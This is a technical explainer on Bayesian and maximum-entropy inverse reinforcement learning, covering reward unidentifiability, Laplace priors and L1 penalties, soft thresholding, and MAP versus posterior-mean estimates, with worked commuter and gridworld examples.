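# Laplace priors and L1 regularization in probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning

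## Inferring a reward from behaviour and why the data leave it open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed behaviour and a model of its environment. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, higher for whatever the agent wants more. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects a lot of reward. IRL is useful when people can do a task but can't write down what they are optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. A competent driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and much else, but would struggle to put exact weights on any of it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter flight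 and predicting taxi routes among the applications.

Behaviour is almost always consistent with more than one reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this set is infinite. An IRL method therefore needs a further preference to choose among the rewards that fit. One option is to prefer sparse rewards, in which most of the feature weights (or most of the values at individual states) are exactly zero. Bayesian methods express this preference as a Laplace prior, and maximum-entropy methods as an L1 penalty.

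### Decision processes and feature expectations

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The dynamics are deterministic if taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

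In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) fitted a reward to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns.

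Those counts are features. With $n$ features $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, a linear reward is $R(s,a) = \sum_j w_j f_j(s,a)$. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$ then has discounted feature totals

$$f_j(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t f_j(s_t,a_t),$$

and its total reward is just $w \cdot f(\tau)$. The feature expectation of $f_j$ is the average of this total over trajectories. Averaging over the $m$ demonstrations gives the observed value, $\tilde f_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_j(\tau_i)$, and averaging over the trajectories that a model with weights $w$ predicts gives $\mathbb{E}_w[f_j]$. Feature expectations matter because a policy's expected reward depends on its behaviour only through them. If a learner matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, it earns the same reward as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. As Abbeel and Ng stress, it can do this without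 ever recovering those weights.

For example, a commuter might choose between two routes to work, with no discounting. The motorway takes 20 minutes and has 6 turns, the side streets take 26 minutes and have 2 turns, and both cross the same bridge once. She takes the motorway on seven of ten mornings, so her observed feature expectations are 21.8 minutes, 4.8 turns and 1 bridge crossing.

### Two models of a fallible demonstrator

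If a person doesn't take the same route on all ten mornings, any reward that makes one route strictly better than the others makes some of her choices suboptimal. Probabilistic IRL handles this with a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour given a reward.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, puts the randomness in each action:

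$$P(a \mid s, w) = \frac{\exp(\eta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\eta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\eta = 0$ the demonstrator picks at random, and as $\eta$ grows she settles on the best action. The likelihood of a whole record is the product of the action probabilities at each step.

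Maximum-entropy IRL puts the randomness in the whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues look for the distribution over trajectories that reproduces the observed feature expectations and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible, in the sense of having the highest entropy. With deterministic dynamics the answer has the form

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over all available trajectories with the same start. The restriction to deterministic dynamics has a reason. If transitions are random, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories favours actions with uncertain outcomes, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend a variant, causal entropy, that counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two coincide when the dynamics are deterministic.

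The Bayesian model divides probability among the actions at each junction, while the maximum-entropy model divides it among whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two share a road before splitting. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Bayesian model gives each exit at the first junction a probability of one half, because both have the same $Q^*$, and then divides the shared road's half equally between its two routes, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25%.

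*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives a junction-by-junction form of the trajectory model. An action's probability is still the exponential of a value, but the value of what lies ahead is $\log \sum_{a'} \exp(\cdot)$ over later actions instead of the maximum used in $Q^*$. Without discounting, this adds $\log 2$ to the value of the exit with two equal routes behind it, which turns the even split into two to one.

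On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, Ziebart and colleagues found that the trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action model. The models differed more in the probability they assigned to the routes drivers actually took. The average log probability was −6.85 for the trajectory model and −7.91 for the action model, so the trajectory model assigned nearly three times the probability to a typical route. For the commuter, who faces a single fork, the two models agree when $\eta = 1$.

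### From a likelihood to an estimate

A prior $P(w)$ is a probability distribution over rewards that the analyst fixes before looking at the demonstrations $D$. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\, P(w).$$

Reporting a single reward requires summarising the posterior. The posterior mean averages all rewards, weighted by their posterior probability, and minimises the expected squared error. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the reward with the highest posterior density. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks, and any one of them may be unrepresentative. Choi and Kim prefer the MAP estimate because the mean includes rewards that are inconsistent with the observed behaviour.

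With a flat prior, the MAP estimate is simply the maximum-likelihood estimate, which minimises the log loss $L(w) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log P(\tau_i \mid w)$. In the maximum-entropy model the slope of this loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] - \tilde f_j,$$

so at the minimum the predicted and observed feature expectations agree.

### What the behaviour cannot settle

The best-known example of this ambiguity is the reward that is zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour if the only requirement is that the demonstrator act optimally. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists constant rewards first among the reasons IRL has no unique answer. Under the two likelihoods, however, a zero reward can fit the data worse than other rewards. Zero weights predict that the commuter splits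 her mornings evenly. Her record is only about 2.3 times as probable under a 70/30 split, so the ten mornings are weak evidence that she has a preference.

A constant added to the reward at every step can be detected only if trajectories differ in length. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, the constant changes every total by the same amount and cancels in the normalisation. Otherwise, it changes each total in proportion to the trajectory's length, and the data can help determine its value. The taxi model learned a fixed penalty of this sort, equivalent to 1.4 seconds per road segment.

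The data also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $c$ multiplies $Q^*$ by $c$, so dividing $\eta$ by $c$ leaves the action probabilities unchanged. A commuter with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore behave exactly like one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Only the product $\eta w$ affects the likelihood. The trajectory model has no separate $\eta$ because its weights already include that factor. Fixing $\eta$ by convention removes the ambiguity, but the chosen value matters once a prior or penalty discourages large $w$.

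Potential shaping is subtler. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory that ends at $s_T$, the added terms telescope to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero at the destination, the return of every route from home changes by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the differences between routes stay the same. It's like paying the commuter to enter the old town and charging her the same amount to leave. In a discounted problem that never ends, adding a constant to the reward is the special case where $\Phi$ is constant. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies, and that no other transformation except positive rescaling is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the MDP.

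A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how bad each mistake is, but the data still cannot rule out potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that the Bayesian action model and the causal-entropy model leave exactly the same ambiguity even with infinite data. This ambiguity consists of potential shaping and the freedom to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If rewards depend only on state and action, only shaping remains. Kang states that two such rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy if and only if they differ by shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much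 more general state and action spaces, and adds that the reward can also change freely wherever the expert's policy never goes.

Finally, there are features that never vary. Every route crosses the bridge once, so the predicted and observed bridge crossings agree for any weight, the slope of $L$ in that direction is zero, and the commuter might love the bridge or hate it. The same thing can happen to combinations of features. Her seven-to-three split fixes the difference in total reward between the routes at $\log(7/3) \approx 0.85$, which gives

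$$-6\,w_{\text{minutes}} + 4\,w_{\text{turns}} \approx 0.85.$$

This is one equation in two unknowns, so more than one reward fits it. Her reward might fall by 0.14 per minute and not depend on turns. It might rise by 0.21 per turn and not depend on time. Or it might fall by 0.50 per minute and 0.54 per turn.

For linear rewards in the trajectory model, one condition covers all of these cases except scale. Two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ give the same predictions exactly when $(w - w') \cdot f(\tau)$ takes the same value on every available trajectory from a given start. Shaping therefore makes the weights ambiguous only to the extent that the chosen features can express it. A reward with a separate weight for every state and action can express all of it, while a reward with 22 road features can express much less.

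### Which ambiguity more data would remove

The estimate of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.7 after ten mornings, which would fall to about 0.07 after a thousand mornings at the same frequencies. This part of the ambiguity is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

The demonstrations also fail to determine the weight of a feature that varies among the available routes but happens not to vary in the routes she takes. If she never takes a toll tunnel, for example, the likelihood keeps increasing as the toll's weight goes to minus infinity. Ten mornings are far too little evidence for such an extreme weight, and a single trip through the tunnel would rule it out.

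Observing a million more mornings on the same two roads would not determine the reward for the bridge or the trade-off between minutes and turns. Observing behaviour in a different environment would help. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch argued in 2021 that observing the optimal policy under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. The alternative is to assume more about the reward. Econometricians, for instance, often assume that the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. Kang gives a proof that this determines the remaining rewards, provided the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor are known.

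Gleave and Toyer advise ignoring scale and shaping, since neither ever changes the optimal policy. So the leftover ambiguity is mostly harmless for a learner that only imitates the commuter on the same roads, but it matters when the options change. Suppose a ring road opens that takes 24 minutes and 10 turns and crosses the same bridge. A reward that only penalizes minutes and one that only favours turns fit her past behaviour equally well, but the trajectory model predicts that she takes the ring road on 28% of mornings under the first and 62% under the second.

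One way for a learner to choose among equally good explanations is to prefer rewards with few nonzero weights. With this preference, it would leave out the bridge and pass over the infinitely many rewards that mix minutes with turns. It would still have to choose between the minutes-only and turns-only rewards, which each have a single nonzero weight. Ramachandran and Amir open with a similar four-state problem, in which a high reward on any one of three states reasonably explains the same policy. Using a sparsity preference therefore requires some way of choosing among such candidates, and some reason to think that the demonstrator's own reward is sparse.

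## The Laplace prior and the penalty it implies

A preference for sparse rewards enters Bayes' rule through the prior. The usual choice gives each weight its own Laplace density, centred on zero:

$$p(w_j) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|w_j|}{b}\right).$$

The scale $b$ is the average absolute value of a weight under the prior, so a small $b$ means a strong prior belief that weights are close to zero. The variance is $2b^2$.

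The obvious alternative to a Laplace prior is a Gaussian with the same variance. The Laplace density is about 1.77 times as high at zero, where it has a sharp peak and the Gaussian has a rounded one. The Gaussian is higher between roughly 0.5 and 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Beyond that the Laplace is higher again, because its log density falls linearly with distance from zero, while the Gaussian's falls with the square of the distance. A weight more than four standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 290 under the Laplace prior and about 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian. The Laplace prior therefore suits an analyst who expects many weights near zero and a few large ones.

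### Sparse in states or sparse in features

An analyst can put a Laplace prior on the reward of each state or on the feature weights. The first choice expresses the belief that most states have zero reward, and the second that most features do not matter. The two priors coincide if every state has its own feature, but otherwise the rewards can be sparse when the weights are not, and vice versa.

Suppose the commuter cares only about time. Then her reward has one nonzero weight, but every road segment has a nonzero reward because every segment takes time to drive. On a map the size of Pittsburgh's, a prior on state rewards would penalize 300,000 separate nonzero rewards for this one preference.

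The opposite case is just as easy to build. Take four car parks and describe them by two yes/no features, $x$ for "covered" and $y$ for "central". The reward has a constant, a weight for each feature and a weight for having both. A driver who wants only the car park that is neither covered nor central has the reward

$$R = 1 - x - y + xy.$$

Only one of the four states has a nonzero reward, but all four weights are nonzero. With ten such features and all their combinations, rewarding a single state out of 1,024 takes 1,024 nonzero weights.

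Recent work makes other assumptions about the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) uses a prior that is sparse in states. It draws a random number of goal states, gives each a random weight and sets the reward to zero everywhere else. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that vary over time, and compare the assumption that the reward rarely changes with the assumption that it combines only a few features. The first assumption gives a sparsification problem, which they solve exactly in polynomial time. The second gives a matrix rank minimisation problem, for which they use convex approximations.

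*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) applies both an L1 and a squared penalty to the change in the weights at each update. This makes the algorithm adjust the weights of a few important features at a time. The final weights need not be sparse, since many sparse updates can add up to a dense vector.

### Ramachandran and Amir's case for the prior

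Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Laplace prior on state rewards for IRL in 2007. They reasoned that many real decision problems have "parsimonious reward structures", in which most states have negligible rewards. This is an argument for expecting small rewards, and they offered a Gaussian prior on the same grounds, without saying when to prefer one over the other. Choi and Kim likewise recommend either prior when the analyst expects rewards to be close to particular values, which need not be zero.

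Ramachandran and Amir give the density as $\frac{1}{2\sigma}e^{-|r|/2\sigma}$, which integrates to 2 instead of 1. The missing factor of 1/2 doesn't matter because it cancels when the posterior is normalised. Their $\sigma$ is half of $b$, not the standard deviation.

For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and most states have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) suggests a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range. But the printed formula is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. A Laplace prior comes closer to the pattern of a few high rewards among many low ones.

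"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) doesn't test the Laplace prior. Its main experiment used a uniform prior to infer rewards in randomly generated decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The true rewards were drawn from a Gaussian, so hardly any state had a reward of exactly zero, and the results provide little evidence for or against assuming sparse rewards. A second experiment, on simulated adventure games, compared uniform and Gaussian priors with an Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states. The Ising prior did significantly better.

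Choi and Kim also tested only uniform and Gaussian priors, but in one set of gridworlds the choice of prior greatly affected how well they recovered the reward, while barely affecting how well they imitated the expert. With 36 region weights and ten demonstrations of 50 steps, MAP estimation with a uniform prior gave weights at an average distance of 4.45 from the truth. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the weights, the distance was 0.83. Setting every weight to zero would have given a distance of about 1.9, so the uniform prior did worse than an estimate that ignored the data. The resulting behaviour was similar under both priors, with a loss of 0.13 for the uniform and 0.16 for the Gaussian. The experiment doesn't show whether a Laplace prior would do as well on sparse rewards.

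### From the prior to a penalty

If the weights are independent, their densities multiply, and the prior on the whole vector is proportional to $\exp(-\sum_j |w_j|/b)$. By the definition of the log loss, the likelihood of the $m$ demonstrations is $\exp(-m\,L(w))$. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log P(w \mid D) = m\,L(w) + \frac{1}{b}\sum_j |w_j| + \text{constant}.$$

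The MAP estimate minimises the right-hand side, so it minimises the loss plus an L1 penalty of strength $1/b$. A Gaussian prior similarly gives a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

This identity holds for any likelihood. In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it produces the lasso, the standard L1-penalised regression. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the weight of the L1 penalty added to the squared error as $2\sigma^2/b$, so under the same prior, noisier data lead to a heavier penalty.

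Demonstrator noise has a similar effect in the Bayesian action model, where the penalty on the product $\eta w$ has strength $1/(\eta b)$. An analyst who assumes a more reliable demonstrator (a larger $\eta$) without changing $b$ therefore also weakens this penalty.

Dividing the whole expression by $m$ gives the average loss plus a penalty of strength $1/(mb)$, so a fixed prior has less influence as the number of demonstrations grows.

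Ng and Russell used an L1 penalty in 2000 without any probabilities. Their first algorithm, for a known optimal policy $\pi$ and a separate reward for each state, maximises

$$\sum_s \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \Big( \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s') \mid s, \pi(s)] - \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s') \mid s, a] \Big) - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from following $\pi$ from the next state $s'$. The first sum measures how clearly the expert's action beats the next-best one, and the constraints are that $\pi$ must be optimal and that no reward may exceed a bound $R_{\max}$ in size. As Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper, explains, Ng and Russell regarded small rewards as simpler. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* adds that the L1 form favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, and one of Ng and Russell's own examples rewards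 a single state. There is a critical value of $\lambda$ above which the best reward is zero everywhere, and just below it the reward is already well away from zero. The jump occurs because both terms double when all the rewards double. If any reward scores above zero, it pays to scale it up until it reaches the bound.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive this critical value and suggest searching for a $\lambda$ just below it, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. On a 16 × 16 grid with $\lambda = 2$, their recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale), and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. A single run isn't enough to tell how much the penalty contributed. They also note that the method tends to return the zero reward when the demonstrations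 are inconsistent with any one goal, because the optimality constraints then rule out nearly everything else. A likelihood-based method avoids this because it assigns inconsistent actions a low probability instead of ruling them out.

Ramachandran and Amir state as a theorem that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. They do not include a proof, and only the match between the Laplace prior and the L1 penalty looks exact. In a state with two actions, where the expert's action is better by a margin $\Delta$, the log-likelihood of that choice is $-\log(1 + e^{-\eta\Delta})$. This levels off as $\Delta$ grows, whereas Ng and Russell's objective keeps rising in proportion to $\Delta$. Recovering their algorithm requires a likelihood proportional to the exponential of the margin.

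Choi and Kim list a uniform prior for Ng and Russell because they are describing a different algorithm in Ng and Russell's paper, one that learns feature weights from sampled trajectories. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) likewise show the L1 penalty on the table of state rewards and only a bound on the size of feature weights.

### Why some weights are exactly zero

Hold all the other weights at their estimated values, set $w_j = 0$, and let $g_j$ be the slope of the log-likelihood in $w_j$ at that point. Moving $w_j$ a small distance $\delta$ in the favourable direction raises the log-likelihood by about $|g_j|\,\delta$ and costs $\delta/b$ in penalty. The move isn't worthwhile if

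$$|g_j| < \frac{1}{b},$$

so the weight stays at exactly zero. Under the Gaussian of equal variance the same move costs only $\delta^2/4b^2$. For small enough $\delta$ this is less than the gain, so any nonzero slope, however slight, moves the weight off zero. The difference comes from the shape of the penalty, which *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018) illustrates: the L1 penalty has a corner at zero and, with two weights, a crease along each axis.

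In the maximum-entropy model, the log-likelihood has no separate local peaks, so a weight vector is a MAP estimate if its zero weights pass this test and its other weights balance slope against penalty. For the Bayesian action model, Choi and Kim prove that $Q^*$ is a convex function of the reward, which makes the log-likelihood a difference of two convex functions. Such a difference can have several peaks, so meeting these conditions establishes only a local one. Their gradient method also assumes a differentiable prior, but the Laplace prior has no derivative at zero, where the MAP estimate often places weights. Solvers for L1 problems commonly handle this by alternating a gradient step on the likelihood with the operation below.

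### One weight, worked through

Suppose there is a single weight and the log-likelihood is quadratic, with its peak at $\hat w$ and curvature 4. Take $b = 0.5$. The negative log posterior is then

$$2(w - \hat w)^2 + 2|w|$$

up to a constant. For positive $w$ its slope is $4(w - \hat w) + 2$, which is zero at $w = \hat w - 0.5$. If $\hat w$ is between 0 and 0.5, that solution would be negative, and the minimum is at zero instead. Negative values work the same way, so in general

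$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \operatorname{sign}(\hat w)\,\max(|\hat w| - 0.5,\ 0).$$

This operation, called soft thresholding, moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With curvature $h$, the amount is $1/(hb)$, so more informative data lower the threshold.

A Gaussian prior with the same variance, 0.5, adds the penalty $w^2$ instead of $2|w|$. The MAP estimate is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\hat w$, which is zero only if $\hat w$ is zero.

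| Likelihood peak $\hat w$ | Laplace MAP | Gaussian MAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 4 |

The slope test gives the same result. At $w = 0$, the slope of the log-likelihood is $4\hat w$. This is 1.2 for the first row, which is below the threshold $1/b = 2$, and 8 for $\hat w = 2$, which is above it.

*Predicting Stock Market Crash with Bayesian Generalised Pareto Regression* (2025) describes large weights as relatively unaffected by the Laplace prior, while *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (2026) criticizes the lasso for biasing the size of the coefficients it keeps. Both are right, because the reduction is always 0.5 here, which is a quarter of a weight of 2 but only a twelfth of a weight of 6.

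Problems with many weights usually have no formula this simple, because changing one weight alters the slopes of the others. *Asymptotic Analysis of MAP Estimation via the Replica Method* (2009) finds that in certain very large regression problems, each lasso coefficient still behaves as if someone had added Gaussian noise to its true value and soft-thresholded the result. Assuming the same in IRL would be risky, because reward features such as minutes and miles tend to be correlated.

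### The commuter's reward

Several rewards fit the commuter's ten mornings equally well, and the prior determines which one is selected. With all weights at zero, the maximum-entropy model predicts averages of 23 minutes, 4 turns and 1 bridge crossing, compared with the observed 21.8, 4.8 and 1. The slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is the observed average minus the predicted one, multiplied by ten, which gives −12 for minutes, 8 for turns and 0 for the bridge. If $b$ were below 1/12, the penalty's slope of $1/b$ would exceed all three in magnitude, and every weight would stay at zero.

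With $b = 0.5$, the MAP estimate of the minutes weight is −0.116, and the weights for turns and the bridge are exactly zero. At this minutes weight, the remaining slope for turns is only 1.33, below the threshold of 2, so the turns weight stays at zero. The model predicts that she takes the motorway on two mornings in three, slightly less often than the 70% observed, because shrinking the minutes weight also makes her choices look more random.

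The Laplace prior picks the minutes-only reward over the turns-only reward because the routes differ by six minutes but only four turns, so a smaller weight on minutes explains the same behaviour. If the analyst records time in hours and keeps $b = 0.5$, the time difference becomes 0.1 and the prior picks the turns-only reward instead. The estimated weights are then 0.155 per turn and zero for time, which implies that the driver likes turning and doesn't care how long the trip takes. The minutes-only reward predicts that she will use the new ring road on 30% of mornings, while the turns-only reward predicts 55%.

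Converting minutes to hours multiplies the weight by 60 without changing the commuter's preferences, so keeping the same prior means multiplying its scale by 60 too. Using a single $b$ for all features assumes that one unit of each is likely to matter about equally. An analyst who doesn't believe this needs to rescale the features or give each weight its own $b_j$.

The Laplace prior also does not fully match the belief that motivates it, which is that most features are irrelevant. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) points out that the Laplace distribution is not really a sparse prior, since it is continuous and its draws are almost surely nonzero. With $b = 0.5$, a weight has only an 18% prior chance of being within 0.1 of zero. An analyst who believes that most features are irrelevant could use a spike-and-slab prior, which assigns a positive probability to a weight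 of exactly zero and spreads the rest over other values. Under a Laplace prior, exact zeros appear only at the peak of the posterior, and posterior means and samples generally do not have them.

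## What the full posterior says, beyond its peak

Multiplying a Laplace prior, which is a continuous density, by a likelihood gives another continuous density, which assigns no probability to any single value, including zero. The prior's corner at zero can put the posterior's peak at exactly zero, but a sample from the posterior will essentially never be exactly zero. The posterior mean averages over positive and negative values, so it is exactly zero only if they cancel.

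With a Gaussian prior and a quadratic log-likelihood, this gap doesn't arise, because the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean. *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, likewise explains that ridge regression, which uses a squared penalty, returns a posterior mean, while the lasso returns only a posterior mode.

### What a reported zero leaves out

In the worked example with a single weight, a likelihood peak of 0.3 gave a MAP estimate of zero. The full posterior in that case is

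$$p(w \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-2(w-0.3)^2 - 2|w|\right).$$

Completing the square on each side of zero shows that this density consists of pieces of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, joined at zero. The Gaussian on the right is centred at −0.2 and the one on the left at 0.8, so the density falls in both directions from zero, but more slowly on the right.

As a result, the weight is positive with probability 0.65, up from 0.5 under the prior, and the posterior mean is about 0.15. A 95% interval runs from −0.53 to 0.91, and there is only a 25% chance that the weight is within 0.1 of zero. An analyst who reports only the estimate of zero leaves out the modest evidence that the weight is positive and the possibility that it is as large as 0.9.

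A zero in the MAP estimate also doesn't show how much the data influenced it. The commuter's estimate had zeros for both turns and the bridge. Her behaviour carries no information about the bridge, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. It is symmetric around zero, which makes this one of the rare cases where the posterior mean is also zero. Her behaviour does carry some information about turns. With $b = 0.5$, the posterior probability that she likes turns is about 60%, and the probability that she dislikes minutes is about 64%. The MAP estimate keeps minutes and drops turns, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same.

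At the MAP estimate, the model predicts that the commuter will take the new ring road on 30% of mornings. Averaging the prediction over the whole posterior gives about 44%, because many plausible rewards favour turns and the ring road has ten of them. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) warn more generally in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that point estimates of a reward can mislead when several rewards describe the behaviour equally well.

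### Choi and Kim's case for the peak

Choi and Kim argue for the opposite choice, and their main example is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other sends it back to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to take the first action in every state. The learner is given the optimal action in each state and the three middle rewards, so it has to infer only the rewards at the two ends.

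The MAP reward implied the correct policy. The posterior mean wrongly implied that an agent at the left end should stay there, and with a uniform prior it also implied the wrong action in the second state.

The Gaussian version's set-up favours the peak, though. Choi and Kim centred the two priors on the true rewards, with a variance of 1, but restricted both rewards to between 0 and 1. This truncation leaves the peaks at 0.1 and 1 but moves the means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Heading right from the first state is optimal only if the reward at the right end is at least about 3.9 times the reward at the left end (assuming that a move off either end leaves the agent in place). So the prior peaks at the true rewards, but its mean gives the wrong policy. This doesn't explain the result with the uniform prior, where the MAP estimate succeeded because of the likelihood alone.

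Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on their gridworlds with region weights, where the agent's moves failed 30% of the time. In the table, weight error is the distance between the learned and true weights, and value loss is the true value lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward.

| Weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
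|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Their conclusion that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures holds for the Gaussian prior but not for the uniform prior. With the uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth at all four sizes, and the MAP policy was also worse at 64 weights.

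The MAP estimate's lead in the Gaussian rows is also odd because the true weights came from that Gaussian. If the likelihood is right as well, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean. One possible explanation is that the sampler that computed the mean did not converge. It took much longer than the MAP search, and the table of results has no entries for it at 576 or 1,024 weights. The likelihood may also have been wrong, since it describes a noisy demonstrator and the data came from an optimal one. With only ten training sets, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that the MAP estimate is easier to compute than that it summarizes a posterior better.

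A second experiment used a simulated car race with five features. An expert who liked speed had a weight of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed and zero for everything else. The expert needed 20 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the MAP policy and 33 for the posterior mean's policy. Both estimates put the weight for speed too high, at 0.29 for the MAP and 0.32 for the mean. Both also gave nonzero weights to the three features that the expert ignored, including about −0.2 for leaving the track.

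That expert would have been a natural test for a Laplace prior, but here too Choi and Kim used only Gaussian priors.

### Acting on the whole posterior

One reply to Choi and Kim's complaint about inconsistent rewards is that a learner choosing how to act needs a good policy rather than a representative reward, and it can score each policy against every reward in the posterior.

If the only goal is to maximize expected return, the learner can plan with the posterior mean reward. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected return. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses the same criterion, defining the best reward for imitation as the one whose optimal policy has the highest average return given the remaining uncertainty. By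 this standard, anyone who accepts the posterior in the five-state chain should choose the optimal policy for the mean reward, and if that policy looks absurd, the problem lies in the prior or the likelihood.

The full posterior also lets a learner account for risk. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes choosing the policy that best balances expected return against conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst few percent of cases. For the single weight above, suppose an action adds one unit of the feature. Its value is zero under the MAP estimate, 0.15 on average over the full posterior, and −0.57 on average over the worst 5% of the posterior. A risk-neutral learner would take the action and a sufficiently cautious one would not, while a learner with only the MAP estimate would be indifferent.

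The obstacle is mostly computational, because sampling from the posterior usually means solving the decision problem again for each candidate reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions, and notes that Bayesian IRL methods often compute a posterior and then optimise a policy only for its mean or MAP reward.

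### Why there can be several peaks

A search for the MAP estimate under the Bayesian action model may stop at a local maximum below the global one, because $Q^*$ is convex in the reward. Each policy's value is linear in the reward, and $Q^*$ is the maximum of these values. The log-likelihood of a choice includes the chosen action's $Q^*$ with a positive sign, so it can fail to be concave.

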